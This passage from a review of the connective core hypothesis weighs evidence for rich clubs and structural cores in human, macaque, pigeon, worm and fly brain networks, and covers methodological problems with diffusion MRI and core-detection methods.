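The cat also has a higher knotty-centre index than the human, which Shanahan and Wildie call counter-intuitive. The cat map covers only one hemisphere, so they analysed each human hemisphere separately, but this lowered the human index further. They don't conclude that cats have a more pronounced core, because the maps were made with different methods and networks that differ in size and number of connections are hard to compare.

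### Cores and peripheries

Outside neuroscience, researchers often look for a core by contrasting it with a periphery. In the ideal network of the sociologists Borgatti and Everett, every core node has an edge to every other node, and peripheral nodes have no edges to one another. Their algorithm searches for the division of a real network that best fits this ideal. In *Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (2012), Rombach, Porter and colleagues instead gave each node a score, which avoids having to decide exactly where the core ends. They tried 10,000 combinations of core size and boundary sharpness, and raised a node's score for belonging to good cores of any size.

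Lee, Cucuringu and Porter (2013), in *Density-based and transport-based core-periphery structures in networks*, compared Rombach and colleagues' score with one for transport networks. To compute the transport score, they removed each edge in turn, found the shortest detour between its two ends, and counted how often each node lay on a detour. In a network of 62 dolphins, only one animal, SN4, ranked in the top five for both scores and for betweenness. The dolphin with the highest betweenness was not in the top five for either score.

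The detour score could not identify the core in the 20-node network above, because every node would get the same score even though the core nodes carry all the traffic between modules. Each core node and each module node belongs to one fully linked group of four, and a detour around a missing link never leaves that group. The link between a core node and its gateway has no detour around it.

A deeper difficulty is that a network divided into just one core and one periphery can't have more core-periphery structure than its degrees predict, as Kojaku and Masuda (2017) proved in *Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network*. The null model is a set of random networks in which each node has the same number of edges as in the real one. If the core nodes have more edges to each other than in the random networks, they must have fewer to the periphery. The peripheral nodes must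 then have more edges to each other, so the periphery is also denser than expected, whereas a core-periphery structure needs it to be sparser.

They illustrated this with a well-known network of friendships in a karate club, with 34 members and 78 edges. The core that Borgatti and Everett's algorithm finds has five edges inside it, fewer than the 13 or so expected from its members' degrees, so it looks like a core only because its members have many friends.

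This result doesn't rule out a connective core. Kojaku and Masuda show that a core and periphery can be stronger than expected if the network also contains another structure, such as a separate community, and Shanahan has always assumed that the core sits among modules. Their proof also concerns the number of edges, whereas betweenness depends on where those edges lead. But the result reveals a tension in the hypothesis. Hubs need links to each other to couple distant processes and links to the rest of the brain to broadcast, and a hub of a given degree can have more of one kind only by having fewer of the other.

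Many core-detection methods also lack a proper test of whether a core exists. *Statistical inference for core-periphery structures* (2025) points out that they return a core even for networks generated without one. Existing tests generally use a null model in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to have an edge, so they can report a core when node degrees merely vary widely. *A Comprehensive Review of Core-Periphery and Community Detection Paradigms* (2025) describes a stricter test that compares a network's core-periphery score with the scores of random networks that have the same degrees.

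### Is there one core to find?

Shanahan and Wildie regarded the measures as complementary views of a network. They noted that a network can contain many sets of nodes that score almost as well as the best one, and suggested describing families of overlapping sets instead of searching for a single ideal one. A network can also have two equally good knotty centres, which they thought might be relevant to people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated.

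Different measures can identify different cores in the same network. When Shanahan and colleagues analysed 52 regions of the pigeon's forebrain, they found five hubs, a rich club of three of those hubs, and a knotty centre containing the same three plus one non-hub region. The innermost *k*-core contained about half the network. The team called the five hubs the connective core because they ranked highly for both degree and betweenness and were among the last regions removed in the finer version of *k*-core decomposition. That choice is reasonable, but it relies on judgement to combine several measures, and another team could defend a core of three.

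Regions that appear under several measures are the safest candidates for the connective core. Whether a region at the edge is included depends on the method. In humans, for example, the superior frontal cortex is in the compact knotty centre but not in Hagmann's structural core, even though both analyses used the same scans. This difference matters because Dehaene and Changeux expected workspace neurons to be densest in the prefrontal cortex, which includes part of the superior frontal cortex.

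## Does the human brain have a connective core?

Maps of the human brain's connections contain a set of central regions with many links to one another. Sporns and van den Heuvel (2013), in *Network maps of the human brain's rich club*, ask whether the brain has "a central connective core", a phrase close to Shanahan's. Studies agree fairly well that such a set exists, but less well on which regions belong to it. Nearly all of them rely on diffusion MRI, which can show false connections and miss real ones.

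### From moving water to a matrix

Water in the brain diffuses more easily along a bundle of nerve fibres than across it. A diffusion scan measures this movement in many directions within each voxel, a block of tissue two or three millimetres wide. Hagmann, Cammoun and colleagues (2008) built a network from such scans in *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex*.

Hagmann and colleagues divided the cortex into 66 regions, using its folds as landmarks, and divided these into 998 patches of about 1.5 square centimetres. Software then started about three million lines at points throughout the white matter and extended each one in both directions, one millimetre at a time. On entering a new voxel, the line followed whichever direction of strong diffusion was closest to its current course. The software stopped any line that turned too sharply, and completed a line when both of its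 ends had left the white matter. Between half and two thirds of the lines connected areas of cortex, and the researchers kept those.

The result is a matrix with one row and one column for each patch. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the density of lines between patches *i* and *j*, or 0 if there are none. Hagmann and colleagues divided by length because longer bundles contain more starting points and so collect more lines. They also corrected for patch size. One person's matrix had 14,865 links, about 3 per cent of the 497,503 possible pairs.

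Each line is an estimate of where a bundle of fibres runs. Water diffuses equally in both directions along a bundle, so the matrix also can't show which way signals travel.

### The structural core

Hagmann and colleagues scanned five men aged 24 to 32. They ranked the regions on six measures, including degree, betweenness and resistance to *k*-core decomposition, and identified a structural core of eight regions in each hemisphere. (Shanahan and Wildie's comparison used a list of 14 regions rather than these 16.) Most of the core is towards the back of the brain, and much of it lies near the midline, where the two hemispheres face each other. It includes the precuneus, the posterior cingulate cortex and the superior and inferior parietal cortex.

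When Hagmann and colleagues treated the core as a single module, its connections made up more than 70 per cent of the total connection weight between modules. Regions with higher betweenness also tended to have more blood flow in an earlier study of the brain at rest. Both findings are consistent with the rest of the brain using the core heavily, though blood flow at rest does not show what a region is communicating.

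The structural core's location fits poorly with Dehaene and Changeux's emphasis on the prefrontal cortex, because the core includes no part of that region. However, Hagmann and colleagues found connector hubs all along the midline, including in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is much further forward than the core. They mapped only the cortex, so they could not test Baars's suggestion that the thalamus is part of the workspace.

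### A rich club of twelve regions

Van den Heuvel and Sporns added subcortical structures in 2011. They scanned 21 adults and divided each brain into 82 regions, 68 in the cortex and 14 below it. Their group network kept only links that appeared in at least 75 per cent of the participants, which reduced the average number of links per region from about 17 in an individual to 12 in the group.

The group network is a small world. Its clustering is 3.3 times that of comparable random networks, and its average path is 1.17 times as long. Dividing the first number by the second gives a small-world ratio of about 2.8, compared with 1 for a random network. But a high ratio reveals little about how a network is organised, as *Rich-club in the brain’s macrostructure* warns, and it does not show that the network has hubs.

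The evidence for a core comes from the rich-club analysis. Van den Heuvel and Sporns found a club of twelve regions at the highest threshold they used: the precuneus, superior frontal cortex, superior parietal cortex, hippocampus, putamen and thalamus on both sides of the brain. Almost every other region has a direct link to at least one of the twelve. Alzforum's *Cortical Hubs to Rich Clubs* reports van den Heuvel's estimate that the hubs have one and a half to two times as many links with one another as expected by chance.

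To measure how central the club is, van den Heuvel and Sporns traced the shortest paths between all the regions outside it. They did the same for 1,000 randomly chosen sets of twelve regions.

| Shortest paths between outside regions that use | Rich club | Random sets, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At least one member of the set | 89% | 32% |
| A link between two members | 66% | 4% |

The second row matters more for Shanahan's hypothesis, because the coupling he describes may need to cross from one hub to another. A path could pass through a single hub even in a brain whose hubs had no links to each other. The comparison favours the club, though, because a random set contains mostly ordinary regions, and any twelve high-degree regions would probably do better. A stricter comparison would use the best-connected regions of randomised networks with the same degrees.

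Van den Heuvel and Sporns also simulated damage by removing links and measuring the change in global efficiency, the average of 1 divided by the path length over all pairs of regions. Shorter paths give a higher score. Removing every link within the club lowered efficiency by up to 18 per cent, while removing the same total connection weight elsewhere lowered it by about 5 per cent at most. Even removing links between the twelve hubs and the rest of the brain did much less harm than removing the links within the club. The importance of the links among the hubs is therefore not fully explained by hubs having many links.

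### What the club costs and what it connects

Long, thick bundles take up space and use energy. Van den Heuvel, Kahn and colleagues used diffusion scans of two groups of 40 people to study these demands in *High-cost, high-capacity backbone for global brain communication* (2012). Links within the rich club accounted for 40 per cent of the network's total communication cost, more than their density alone would predict. The club also carried 69 per cent of the shortest paths between pairs of regions. Many of these paths passed through regions of increasing degree until they reached the club, crossed it, and left through regions of decreasing degree.

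In 2011, van den Heuvel and Sporns found that the twelve regions of the rich club only partly overlap with the default mode network, which suggests that the club does not serve that network alone. The default mode network is a group of regions, including the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, that are more active when people rest than when they do a demanding task.

*An anatomical substrate for integration among functional networks in human cortex* (2013) combined diffusion scans with functional scans of people at rest. The functional scans showed networks of cortical regions whose activity rises and falls together. Every one of these networks contained rich-club regions, and a large proportion of the structural links between networks involved those regions. A connective core should be spread across networks in this way, because if it belonged to a single network, the others could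 reach it only through that one.

### Which regions belong?

The statistical evidence for a rich club is weaker than the large percentages suggest. In the unweighted network, where a link is either present or absent, the test gave *p* = 0.028. Van den Heuvel and Sporns also tested only the range of degrees where the curve already appeared to show a rich club, which makes a low *p* value easier to obtain.

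They would reply that the club is clearer when links are weighted by strength, measured as the number of lines (*p* < 0.001). But the weighted coefficient divides the total strength of the links between hubs by the total strength of an equal number of the network's strongest links. A high value means that hubs have strong links to each other, whereas a high unweighted value means that they have many. The claim that hubs have more links to each other than their degrees predict therefore rests on the unweighted result, which is weaker.

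Replication is a better reply. Grayson, Ray and colleagues (2014), in *Structural and Functional Rich Club Organization of the Brain*, found a structural rich club in both adults and children, using 219 cortical regions and a scanning method that can follow up to three fibre directions in a voxel. They still found the club when they discarded links between neighbouring regions, which scans tend to exaggerate, though its membership was somewhat different.

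| Source | Network | Prominent members of the core or club |
|---|---|---|
| Hagmann and colleagues | 66 cortical regions, 5 adults | Precuneus, cuneus, posterior cingulate and its isthmus, paracentral lobule, superior and inferior parietal cortex, banks of the superior temporal sulcus |
| Van den Heuvel and Sporns | 82 regions, 21 adults | Precuneus, superior parietal and superior frontal cortex, hippocampus, putamen, thalamus |
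| Van den Heuvel and Sporns | 1,170 cortical patches, same adults | Pericalcarine cortex, parahippocampal gyrus and cuneus are the most over-represented |
| Grayson and colleagues | 219 cortical regions, 14 adults and 14 children | Superior medial frontal and anterior cingulate, medial parietal and posterior cingulate, insula, inferior temporal cortex |

The medial parietal cortex, which includes the precuneus, is the region most likely to belong to the rich club. Some of the other differences between studies come from the maps they use, since a study that leaves out the thalamus can't identify it as a member. Membership may also vary between people. Van den Heuvel and Sporns reported high consistency across their participants, but Kocher, Gleichgerrcht and colleagues (2015), in *Individual variability in the anatomical distribution of nodes*, still considered it unclear whether healthy adults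 have their rich-club hubs in the same places.

A second problem is that van den Heuvel and Sporns classed the thalamus and putamen as provincial hubs, which mostly serve their own module, whereas a connective core should consist of connector hubs. They classed the precuneus, superior frontal cortex and superior parietal cortex as connector hubs. On this evidence, the core might be half the size of the rich club.

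However, the network had only four modules, roughly the front and back of each hemisphere. A region could link several specialised systems within the left front quarter and still count as provincial. The label therefore shows that the thalamus does not link distant quarters of the brain as evenly as the precuneus does. Testing whether the thalamus links different kinds of processing would require modules based on function.

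The high-resolution analysis raises a different difficulty. When van den Heuvel and Sporns divided the cortex into 1,170 patches, the pericalcarine cortex had 3.8 times its expected share of rich-club patches in both hemispheres. This region contains the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. The precuneus had only 1.4 times its expected share on the left and 1.8 times on the right, and the superior parietal cortex had about the share expected by chance.

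In workspace theory, early visual areas are specialists whose output competes for access to the workspace. Van den Heuvel and Sporns, who call this analysis exploratory, suggest that the rich club is spread across many functional networks, with some members in each. That would suit a system for linking networks, but it would also divide the core into small, scattered patches, many of them inside specialist regions. The boundary between the specialists and the workspace would then be harder to draw.

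### False and missing connections

A voxel contains many nerve fibres, which may cross, bend or fan out. Van den Heuvel and Sporns used a method that records only one main direction per voxel, so where two bundles cross, a traced line can stop too early or continue along the wrong bundle. They warn that their network probably has too few connections as a result. Hagmann and colleagues used a more sensitive scan that can detect crossings, but still expected it to miss small bundles and some links between the sides of the two hemispheres.

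These errors could create false hubs. A line is more likely to touch a large region than a small one, so large regions may collect false links. Van den Heuvel and Sporns repeated their analysis after dividing the number of lines by the regions' volumes, and the rich club remained. But dividing by volume changes only the strength of each link, not which links exist, so it can't correct the degree of a region that has too many links. The analysis that used small patches of similar size is a better check. In it, the precuneus and superior frontal cortex stayed above their expected share, but the superior parietal cortex did not.

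In a more direct test, Hagmann and colleagues scanned one hemisphere of a macaque's brain and compared the result with published tracer studies. Of the scanned lines, 78.9 per cent ran where tracer studies had reported connections, 15.0 per cent where nobody had established whether a connection exists, and 6.1 per cent where tracer studies had found none.

This is good evidence that most lines follow real routes. It is weaker evidence about an unweighted network, because the percentages are of lines, not links. A strong bundle may contribute thousands of lines and a false link only one or two, but both count equally in an unweighted network. Six per cent of lines could therefore make up a much larger proportion of the links. The comparison also doesn't show how many real connections the scan missed.

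Hagmann and colleagues also added random errors to their matrices and obtained similar results, so their finding of a core should hold despite errors spread evenly across the brain. Uneven errors, which give some regions more false links than others, matter most here.

### Could geometry explain the core?

Even if all the links in these maps are real, they might form a core simply because nearby regions are more likely to connect. Regions in the middle of the brain have many neighbours and are also close to one another.

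Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, tested this idea with tracer data from the macaque. They found that the number of neurons sending a projection over a distance *d* falls off as

*p*(*d*) = *c* e^(−λ*d*), with λ = 0.188 per millimetre.

Each extra 10 millimetres therefore reduces the number to about 15 per cent of what it was. Random networks generated with this rule, but otherwise without regard to which areas were being connected, had a pronounced core and a periphery, and almost the same number of fully interconnected groups of each size as the real cortex. The real cortex contains 13 fully interconnected groups of ten areas, whereas random networks in which distance made no difference contained no such groups of eight or more.

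The random networks in the 2011 rich-club test of the human brain kept each region's degree but not the distances between regions, so a club can pass the test because its members are close together. Hagmann and colleagues describe their core as central in both space and topology, as one would also expect from the distance rule.

The members of the human rich club extend from the frontal lobe to the parietal lobe and down to the thalamus, and the connections among them take a lot of wiring. A preference for short links would not obviously produce such connections, which is some evidence that the rich club is not just a by-product of that preference. A proper test would compare the human brain with random networks that preserve both its degrees and its distances.

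A stronger reply is that geometry explains why there is a core but not what the core does. A town may sit where several valleys meet because of the landscape, but traffic still goes through it. Shanahan allowed that this kind of wiring might have originally arisen to save space and energy. The geometry argument does mean that we can't conclude from the core's existence alone that evolution favoured it for integration.

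### A much denser cortex

The macaque data create a larger problem. Markov and colleagues used the same procedure to inject tracer into each of 29 areas, and found 36 per cent more connections than earlier studies had reported. Most of the new ones were weak and linked distant areas. In total, they found 66 per cent of all possible connections among the 29 areas. In the human network of 82 regions, each region connects to 12 others on average, or about 15 per cent of those possible.

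At such a density, the term "small world" means little. If two thirds of all pairs have a direct link and every other pair is two steps apart, the average path length is about 1.34, however the links are arranged. Clustering is about 0.66 in a random network of this density and can't exceed 1 in any network, so the small-world ratio can't be much more than 1.5. Markov and colleagues conclude that the cortex is too dense to be a small-world network of the kind Watts and Strogatz described.

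They did find a core of 17 areas, with 92 per cent of the possible connections among them, compared with 49 per cent among the other 12 areas. But a core that includes more than half the areas studied is hardly a small set of hubs. It also carries a smaller share of the shortest paths between peripheral areas. Since 49 per cent of the possible connections between those areas exist, at most 51 per cent of the shortest paths can go through the core, if every link counts equally. The corresponding figure for the human rich club was 89 per cent. Shanahan's argument assumes that most processes have no direct connection to each other, which looks doubtful at the scale of whole cortical areas.

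Most of these connections are very weak, however. Their strengths range over five orders of magnitude, and Markov and colleagues could remove about three quarters of the links, starting with the weakest, before a measure of the network's overall bandwidth changed. A direct connection made by a handful of neurons may give one area little influence over another, so the two might still depend on a stronger route through the core. Shanahan's processes can also be much smaller than a cortical area, and two small groups of neurons may have no direct connection even if their areas do.

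Dismissing weak connections is only a limited defence of the hypothesis. The strongest connections are mostly short and tend to join areas within the same functional region. Links between the core and the periphery are weaker on average than links within either. A core that broadcasts to the whole cortex would have to use those weaker links, so researchers can't consistently dismiss weak connections as evidence against the hypothesis while relying on them to support it.

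Nobody can inject tracers into living people, so the true density of connections in the human cortex is unknown. If connections also become less likely with distance in humans, our larger brain might be more sparsely connected than a macaque's. The human maps are still probably missing many weak links, and the figure of 89 per cent depends on which ones are missing.

### Do signals take the shortest path?

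Betweenness and the percentages in the rich-club study rest on the assumption that signals follow shortest paths. A neuron doesn't have the information about the whole network that it would need to choose such a path. It sends its pulses to all the cells it connects to, and the effects may spread along many routes at once. The 89 per cent therefore describes the layout of the network, and the share of actual signals that pass through the rich club could be quite different.

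One reply is that signals may be able to find the hubs using only local information. Many short paths pass through regions of increasing degree, so a signal that tended to move towards better-connected regions would arrive at the rich club. The 2012 cost study suggests that the brain might use such a strategy. Getting from the club to a particular destination would be harder, because many routes lead out of the club.

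In *Communication Efficiency and Congestion of Signal Traffic in Large-Scale Brain Networks*, Mišić, Sporns and McIntosh (2014) simulated signals travelling through a model of the macaque brain, where they could be lost on the way. The rich club handled much of the global communication. The macaque network delivered signals faster than random networks with the same degrees, but lost more of them. These results also make it less likely that the importance of hubs is only a product of how researchers count paths, although the simulated signals simplified what neurons do.

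The objection matters less for broadcast, which has no single destination and so requires no choice of route. Broadcast depends on how quickly activity in the core could reach everywhere else, and almost every region in the 82-region network is one step from a member of the club. The objection is a stronger challenge to the idea that the core is the main route by which one particular process influences another.

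### Hubs in functional networks

In a functional network, where links are correlations in activity, a region can have a high degree because it belongs to a large group, even if it doesn't integrate information from across the brain. Suppose that the activity of 40 regions rises and falls together, forming one functional network, while another five regions form a second. Each region in the first will have at least 39 links, and each in the second may have only four. Ranking regions by degree can therefore make the 40 look like hubs even if none of them has a link to the rest of the brain, in which case the participation coefficient would give them a score of 0.

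Grayson and colleagues found this contrast when they compared structural and functional networks in many of the same people. Both kinds of network had a rich club, in roughly the same places. The structural club was well integrated across the brain's major networks, whereas the functional club was largely divided between them. Hubs divided in this way have many connections but do little to link different systems.

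Grayson and colleagues' results call for caution because only 12 adults and nine children remained after they excluded those who had moved too much in the scanner. They also ignored negative correlations and kept only the strongest positive ones, which would remove many of the weaker correlations between systems. *Richness in Functional Connectivity Depends on the Neuronal Integrity* gives a somewhat different picture. It reports that, in 48 adults, the functional club converged with a previously established structural one, and it describes such clubs as typically including hubs from several networks.

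Even a perfect functional map might not match the wiring. Hagmann and colleagues found that the strength of structural links predicted 62 per cent of the variance in functional links across regions, and 53 per cent for the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex. In *Gradients of structure–function tethering across neocortex*, Vázquez-Rodríguez, Suárez and colleagues found that structure and function match closely in sensory and motor areas but diverge in the default mode network and the salience network, which includes the insula. Several proposed members of the core belong to these two networks, so wiring is a poorer guide to activity in some of the regions that matter most for the hypothesis.

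A more recent approach looks for regions that remain central whatever a person is doing. *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* (2025) uses brain scans taken at rest and during seven tasks to extract cores of regions that influence one another in both directions. It then compares how consistently a region belongs to these cores with how often electrical stimulation of that region makes people perceive something. This comparison connects the search for a core to awareness, which a map of fibres can't do. However, the approach assumes that regions that are always in the core are important for cognition in general. A visual or motor area could always be in the core simply because every task involves looking at a screen and pressing buttons.

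### Damage to hubs

If the core integrates the brain's activity, damage to it should have wide effects. *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* reports that lesions to connector hubs disturb brain networks more widely than other lesions do. This agrees with the results of simulated attacks on the rich club, and van den Heuvel and Sporns predicted that lesions disrupting the club would have particularly strong effects.

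Shanahan's prediction that familiar routines should suffer less than new combinations of skills needs a more specific test. The test would compare patients who have damage to connector hubs with patients who have equally large lesions elsewhere, including some in regions that have many connections but serve mainly one module. If both groups had the same difficulties, the number of connections lost would be enough to explain them.

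Strokes and tumours also rarely stay within one region. Damage near a hub often cuts fibres that merely pass by it, and researchers then wrongly attribute the resulting loss of function to the hub. To avoid this, they would have to map which bundles each patient had lost, using the same scans whose errors make the hubs uncertain.

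## Do other animals have a connective core, and what would that show?

Birds offer a test of the hypothesis because their brains are unlike ours. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago, and most of the bird's equivalent of the cortex consists of clusters of cells rather than layers. If sophisticated cognition requires a connective core, clever birds should have one despite these differences.

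### The pigeon

In his 2012 paper, Shanahan expected the pigeon's core to include the hippocampal formation, which supports long-term memory, and the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which resembles the mammalian prefrontal cortex in function. He noted in a footnote that he and four colleagues were already working on the pigeon's connectome, the map of its brain connections, so the prediction was not blind, at least as printed.

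For that map, Shanahan and colleagues combined more than four decades of tracer studies. It covers 52 forebrain regions in one hemisphere and contains 344 directed connections, about 13 per cent of those possible. The five hubs that make up the pigeon's connective core are:

- the NCL
- the arcopallium dorsale and arcopallium intermedium, which help to control movement
- the area parahippocampalis, part of the hippocampal formation
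- the area corticoidea dorsolateralis, whose connections resemble those of the mammalian cingulate cortex.

The hubs therefore include both of the regions Shanahan named. However, the list of connections shows that only three of the five hubs, the NCL and the two movement regions, all connect to one another. The parahippocampal hub connects to only one of those three, the arcopallium intermedium, and the fifth hub connects, among the hubs, only to the parahippocampal one. Five of the ten possible pairs have a direct connection, a far higher proportion than in the network as a whole, but the hippocampal formation is at the edge of the core. This is why the pigeon's rich club has only three members, which all belong to the same module but also have many connections to other modules.

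How strongly small-world the pigeon's forebrain appears depends on which random networks it is compared with. When the random networks keep each region's number of connections, its small-world ratio is 1.40, between the values for the cat (1.30) and the macaque (1.71). When they keep only the total numbers of regions and connections, the ratio is 1.04, so the forebrain barely differs from them on this measure.

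The data also have gaps. A zero in the matrix means only that nobody has reported a connection, and every known connection counts equally, however weak. A region may look like a hub because many laboratories have studied it and more of its connections are known. Shanahan and colleagues reduced this risk by including only regions that at least one tracer study had targeted. Even so, Markov and colleagues found many unreported connections when they applied one procedure throughout the macaque's cortex, and the same might happen in the pigeon.

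The pigeon is the only bird with a connectome, according to the review *Connectomes*. *The conscious crow* uses the pigeon's map to argue that birds have the network a global workspace needs, but nobody has mapped the hubs of a crow's brain. If crows have the same core as pigeons, the core alone can't explain why crows can do things that pigeons can't.

### Did birds and mammals evolve a core separately?

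Shanahan and colleagues suggest that similar pressures produced similar networks in birds and mammals. If so, the similarity is less likely to be an accident of ancestry, because the networks evolved separately.

The argument applies to only some of the hubs. The hippocampal formation probably descends from a structure in the common ancestor, so its central position in both groups may be inherited. The NCL and the two movement regions probably have no mammalian counterpart that descends from the same structure, so they are better candidates for convergence. Yet the common ancestor could have had a core made of other regions, which each lineage later modified. Comparable maps of lizard and frog brains would help show whether the core arose once or twice.

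Even true convergence would not reveal what the core is for, since both lineages might simply have needed to save space and energy.

### The macaque

*Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex* (Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns, 2012) analysed 242 cortical areas and 4,090 directed connections, collected from 410 tracer studies. It found nested rich clubs of 12 to 45 areas. The 12 areas in the innermost club have 64 per cent of the possible connections among them. This club includes prefrontal, cingulate, parietal and temporal areas, and at least one area from each of the network's five modules, so it is spread more widely than the pigeon's.

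Harriger and colleagues also compared the best-connected areas with those of random networks that have the same degrees, a stricter comparison that the 2011 human study lacked.

| Shortest paths between outside areas that use | Macaque | Random networks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 12 club members | 58.4% | 49.9% |
| A connection between two of them | 12.1% | 6.5% |

Most of the first figure is therefore what we would expect from any 12 areas with so many connections. The second figure is nearly double the random value, so the arrangement of the connections matters for the coupling Shanahan describes. But only about one path in eight crosses between two members of this club. With a larger club of 34 areas, the share is 41.6 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent at random.

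This map is incomplete too. It contains 7 per cent of all possible connections, while Markov and colleagues found 66 per cent among their 29 areas. The two studies divided the cortex differently, but missing data probably explain part of the gap. When Harriger and colleagues added regions below the cortex, only one, a part of the thalamus, joined any of the clubs, whereas the human rich club included the thalamus, hippocampus and putamen.

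### The worm and the fly

In the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a node is a single neuron. *The Rich Club of the C. elegans Neuronal Connectome* (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues, 2013) covers 279 of the worm's 302 neurons and the 2,287 connections between them. It reports a rich club of 11 neurons, all connector hubs. Nine of these are among the ten neurons with the highest betweenness, and nearly all 11 belong to the circuits that move the worm forwards and backwards.

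A method based on paths identifies almost the same core. *The hourglass organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* finds ten neurons that together cover 90 per cent of the paths it analyses, and all ten are in the rich club. By these measures, the worm has a clearer core than the pigeon.

The adult fruit fly, by contrast, has a large and sparsely connected rich club. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, analysed 127,978 neurons and about 2.6 million connections, counting only those with at least five synapses. The rich club they found contains 40,218 neurons. Two of these neurons are 5.4 times as likely to be connected as two neurons chosen from the whole brain, but the probability is still less than one in a thousand.

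| Animal | Node | Number of nodes | Rich club | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | Forebrain region | 52 | 3 | 6% |
| Macaque | Cortical area | 242 | 12 | 5% |
| Worm | Neuron | 279 | 11 | 4% |
| Fly | Neuron | 127,978 | 40,218 | 31% |

Lin and colleagues call their cutoff for the fly's rich club arbitrary, so the exact percentage means little. Their other results also count against a small core. When they removed neurons starting with the best connected, most of the network stayed connected until the remaining neurons had about 50 connections or fewer. It then split into the left and right halves of the brain. They also found no rich club when they ranked neurons by outgoing connections alone, and broadcast depends on outgoing connections.

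A small group of neurons does stand out on a different measure. Lin and colleagues simulated a walker that moved from neuron to neuron along randomly chosen outgoing connections, and it spent 61 per cent of its time at 3 per cent of the neurons. Many of these neurons connect in a region that exchanges signals with the rest of the body. Activity could easily converge on them, but the simulation does not show that they send it back to the whole brain.

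Whether a network's nodes are brain regions or neurons can also change the result. Shih, Sporns and Chiang (2013), in *Toward the Drosophila connectome*, used brain regions as the nodes of their fly network, as in the pigeon study. Rubinov, in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, reports two rich clubs in a network of fly brain regions and two in the mouse. A region contains many neurons, and a signal that enters it through some of them may never reach the others. A rich club of regions therefore doesn't guarantee a rich club of neurons, or the reverse.

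### Are rich clubs too common?

Few people would conclude that a worm has a global workspace just because 11 of its neurons are well connected. If the worm's rich club is not evidence of a workspace, then a rich club alone is not evidence of one in pigeons or humans either.

Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose that every brain with a workspace has a rich club, but so do 90 per cent of brains without one. If we initially gave an animal a 50 per cent chance of having a workspace, finding a rich club would raise that to only about 53 per cent, while finding none would lower it to zero. On these invented figures, the pigeon study could have refuted the hypothesis, but finding a rich club supported it only weakly.

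Rich clubs also occur in networks that nobody would call workspaces. *Graph Theoretic and Motif Analyses of the Hippocampal Neuron Type Potential Connectome* finds one inside the hippocampal formation that includes 56 of its 122 neuron types. The worm has at least two more, in networks that use chemical signals instead of wiring. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* finds one made up of sensory and motor neurons that release chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, whereas the wired club consists of neurons that link other neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* finds one in a network based on small signalling proteins, with 156 members, more than half of the worm's neurons.

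Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that a rich club is a connective core only if it is also small and central to the whole network. These conditions exclude the club inside the hippocampal formation and probably the fly's, but not the worm's wired club, which is small, central and linked to every module.

### Wiring cost and growth order

The objection would be stronger if rich clubs had an explanation unrelated to integration. One possible explanation is that nervous systems minimise wiring, and the distance rule that Markov and colleagues found does produce a core in simulated macaque networks. But minimising wiring alone should favour short connections, and the worm's rich club has long ones. Connections between club members average 0.51 millimetres, compared with 0.18 millimetres between other neurons, and the connections of the 11 club neurons make up 48 per cent of the network's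 total wiring length. Towlson and colleagues conclude that coordinated movement justifies the extra wiring.

The way the worm develops makes that conclusion less secure. *Neural development features* (2011) found that the worm's most highly connected neurons appear early, which gives them more time to connect, although the pattern is less clear for neurons with fewer than 30 connections. The embryo is also much shorter than the adult, so two neurons at opposite ends of the adult may have been close together when they connected. Their connection could then have lengthened as the body grew, in which case it may have needed little material when it formed.

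*Phase transition in the economically modeled growth of a cellular nervous system* (2013) takes this into account by estimating how far apart two neurons were when their connection formed. Its model of the worm's growth still needs a trade-off between the distance a connection has to span and its value to the network. Growth order explains how hubs could form from connections that were short at first, but hubs may still need to be useful. Growth order's importance in larger brains is less certain, because *Developmental time windows for axon growth influence neuronal network topology* (2015) could check its growth model only against the worm, for lack of data on other animals.

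A rich club could also be what biologists call a spandrel, a by-product of other features, as Rubinov's title suggests. In the twelve-town example, the three gate towns all connect to one another in about one in five random networks that preserve each town's number of roads. If the networks must also preserve the existing roads within each valley, each gate town has two roads left to place and the ordinary towns have none, so the gate towns must form a triangle. The rich club therefore follows from the modules and connector hubs. Real brains are less constrained, but a null model that preserves only degrees does not account for this effect.

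### Could workspaces be common?

Another response is to accept that many animals have a workspace. Shanahan comes close to this in *Consciousness as integrated perception, motivation, cognition, and action* (2016), a reply to Colin Klein and Andrew Barron, who argue that insects have subjective experience. They base their argument on functionally equivalent brain structures in insects and vertebrates that combine information about an animal's position, surroundings and needs to select an action.

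This creates a difficulty for workspace theory. A person can pick up a toothbrush while thinking about something else and be unable to say afterwards which way it was pointing. Under the theory, this is unconscious processing, yet the person has done much the same thing as a bee choosing a flower. One could say that both have a basic consciousness and lack only awareness of it. Shanahan rejects this because, as far as the person is concerned, the toothbrush's position made no difference to their experience.

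He proposes instead that the same behaviour can indicate consciousness in one animal and not in another, depending on whether the response integrates whatever resources the animal has. Picking up the toothbrush uses a small part of a human brain's abilities, while choosing a flower might use most of a bee's. Workspace theory would then apply to birds and potentially to insects.

But a relative standard has no obvious lower limit. A worm has few resources, and switching between forward and backward movement might integrate most of them. Shanahan's account of how we recognise consciousness in a cat is more demanding. A cat will wait by a hole for a mouse it can no longer see, and it weighs food, danger and company before committing its whole body to one action. If waiting for an unseen object is a requirement and not just an example, it would exclude many simple animals, but then behaviour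 would decide which animals qualify, and the rich club would add little.

Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, also extend the workspace beyond mammals and birds, but place it in a different part of the brain. They start from a theory that links minimal consciousness to open-ended learning, and argue that the theory's architecture corresponds to Dehaene and Changeux's. They suggest that in vertebrates whose lineages branched off early, the workspace is the event memory system located in the counterpart of the hippocampus.

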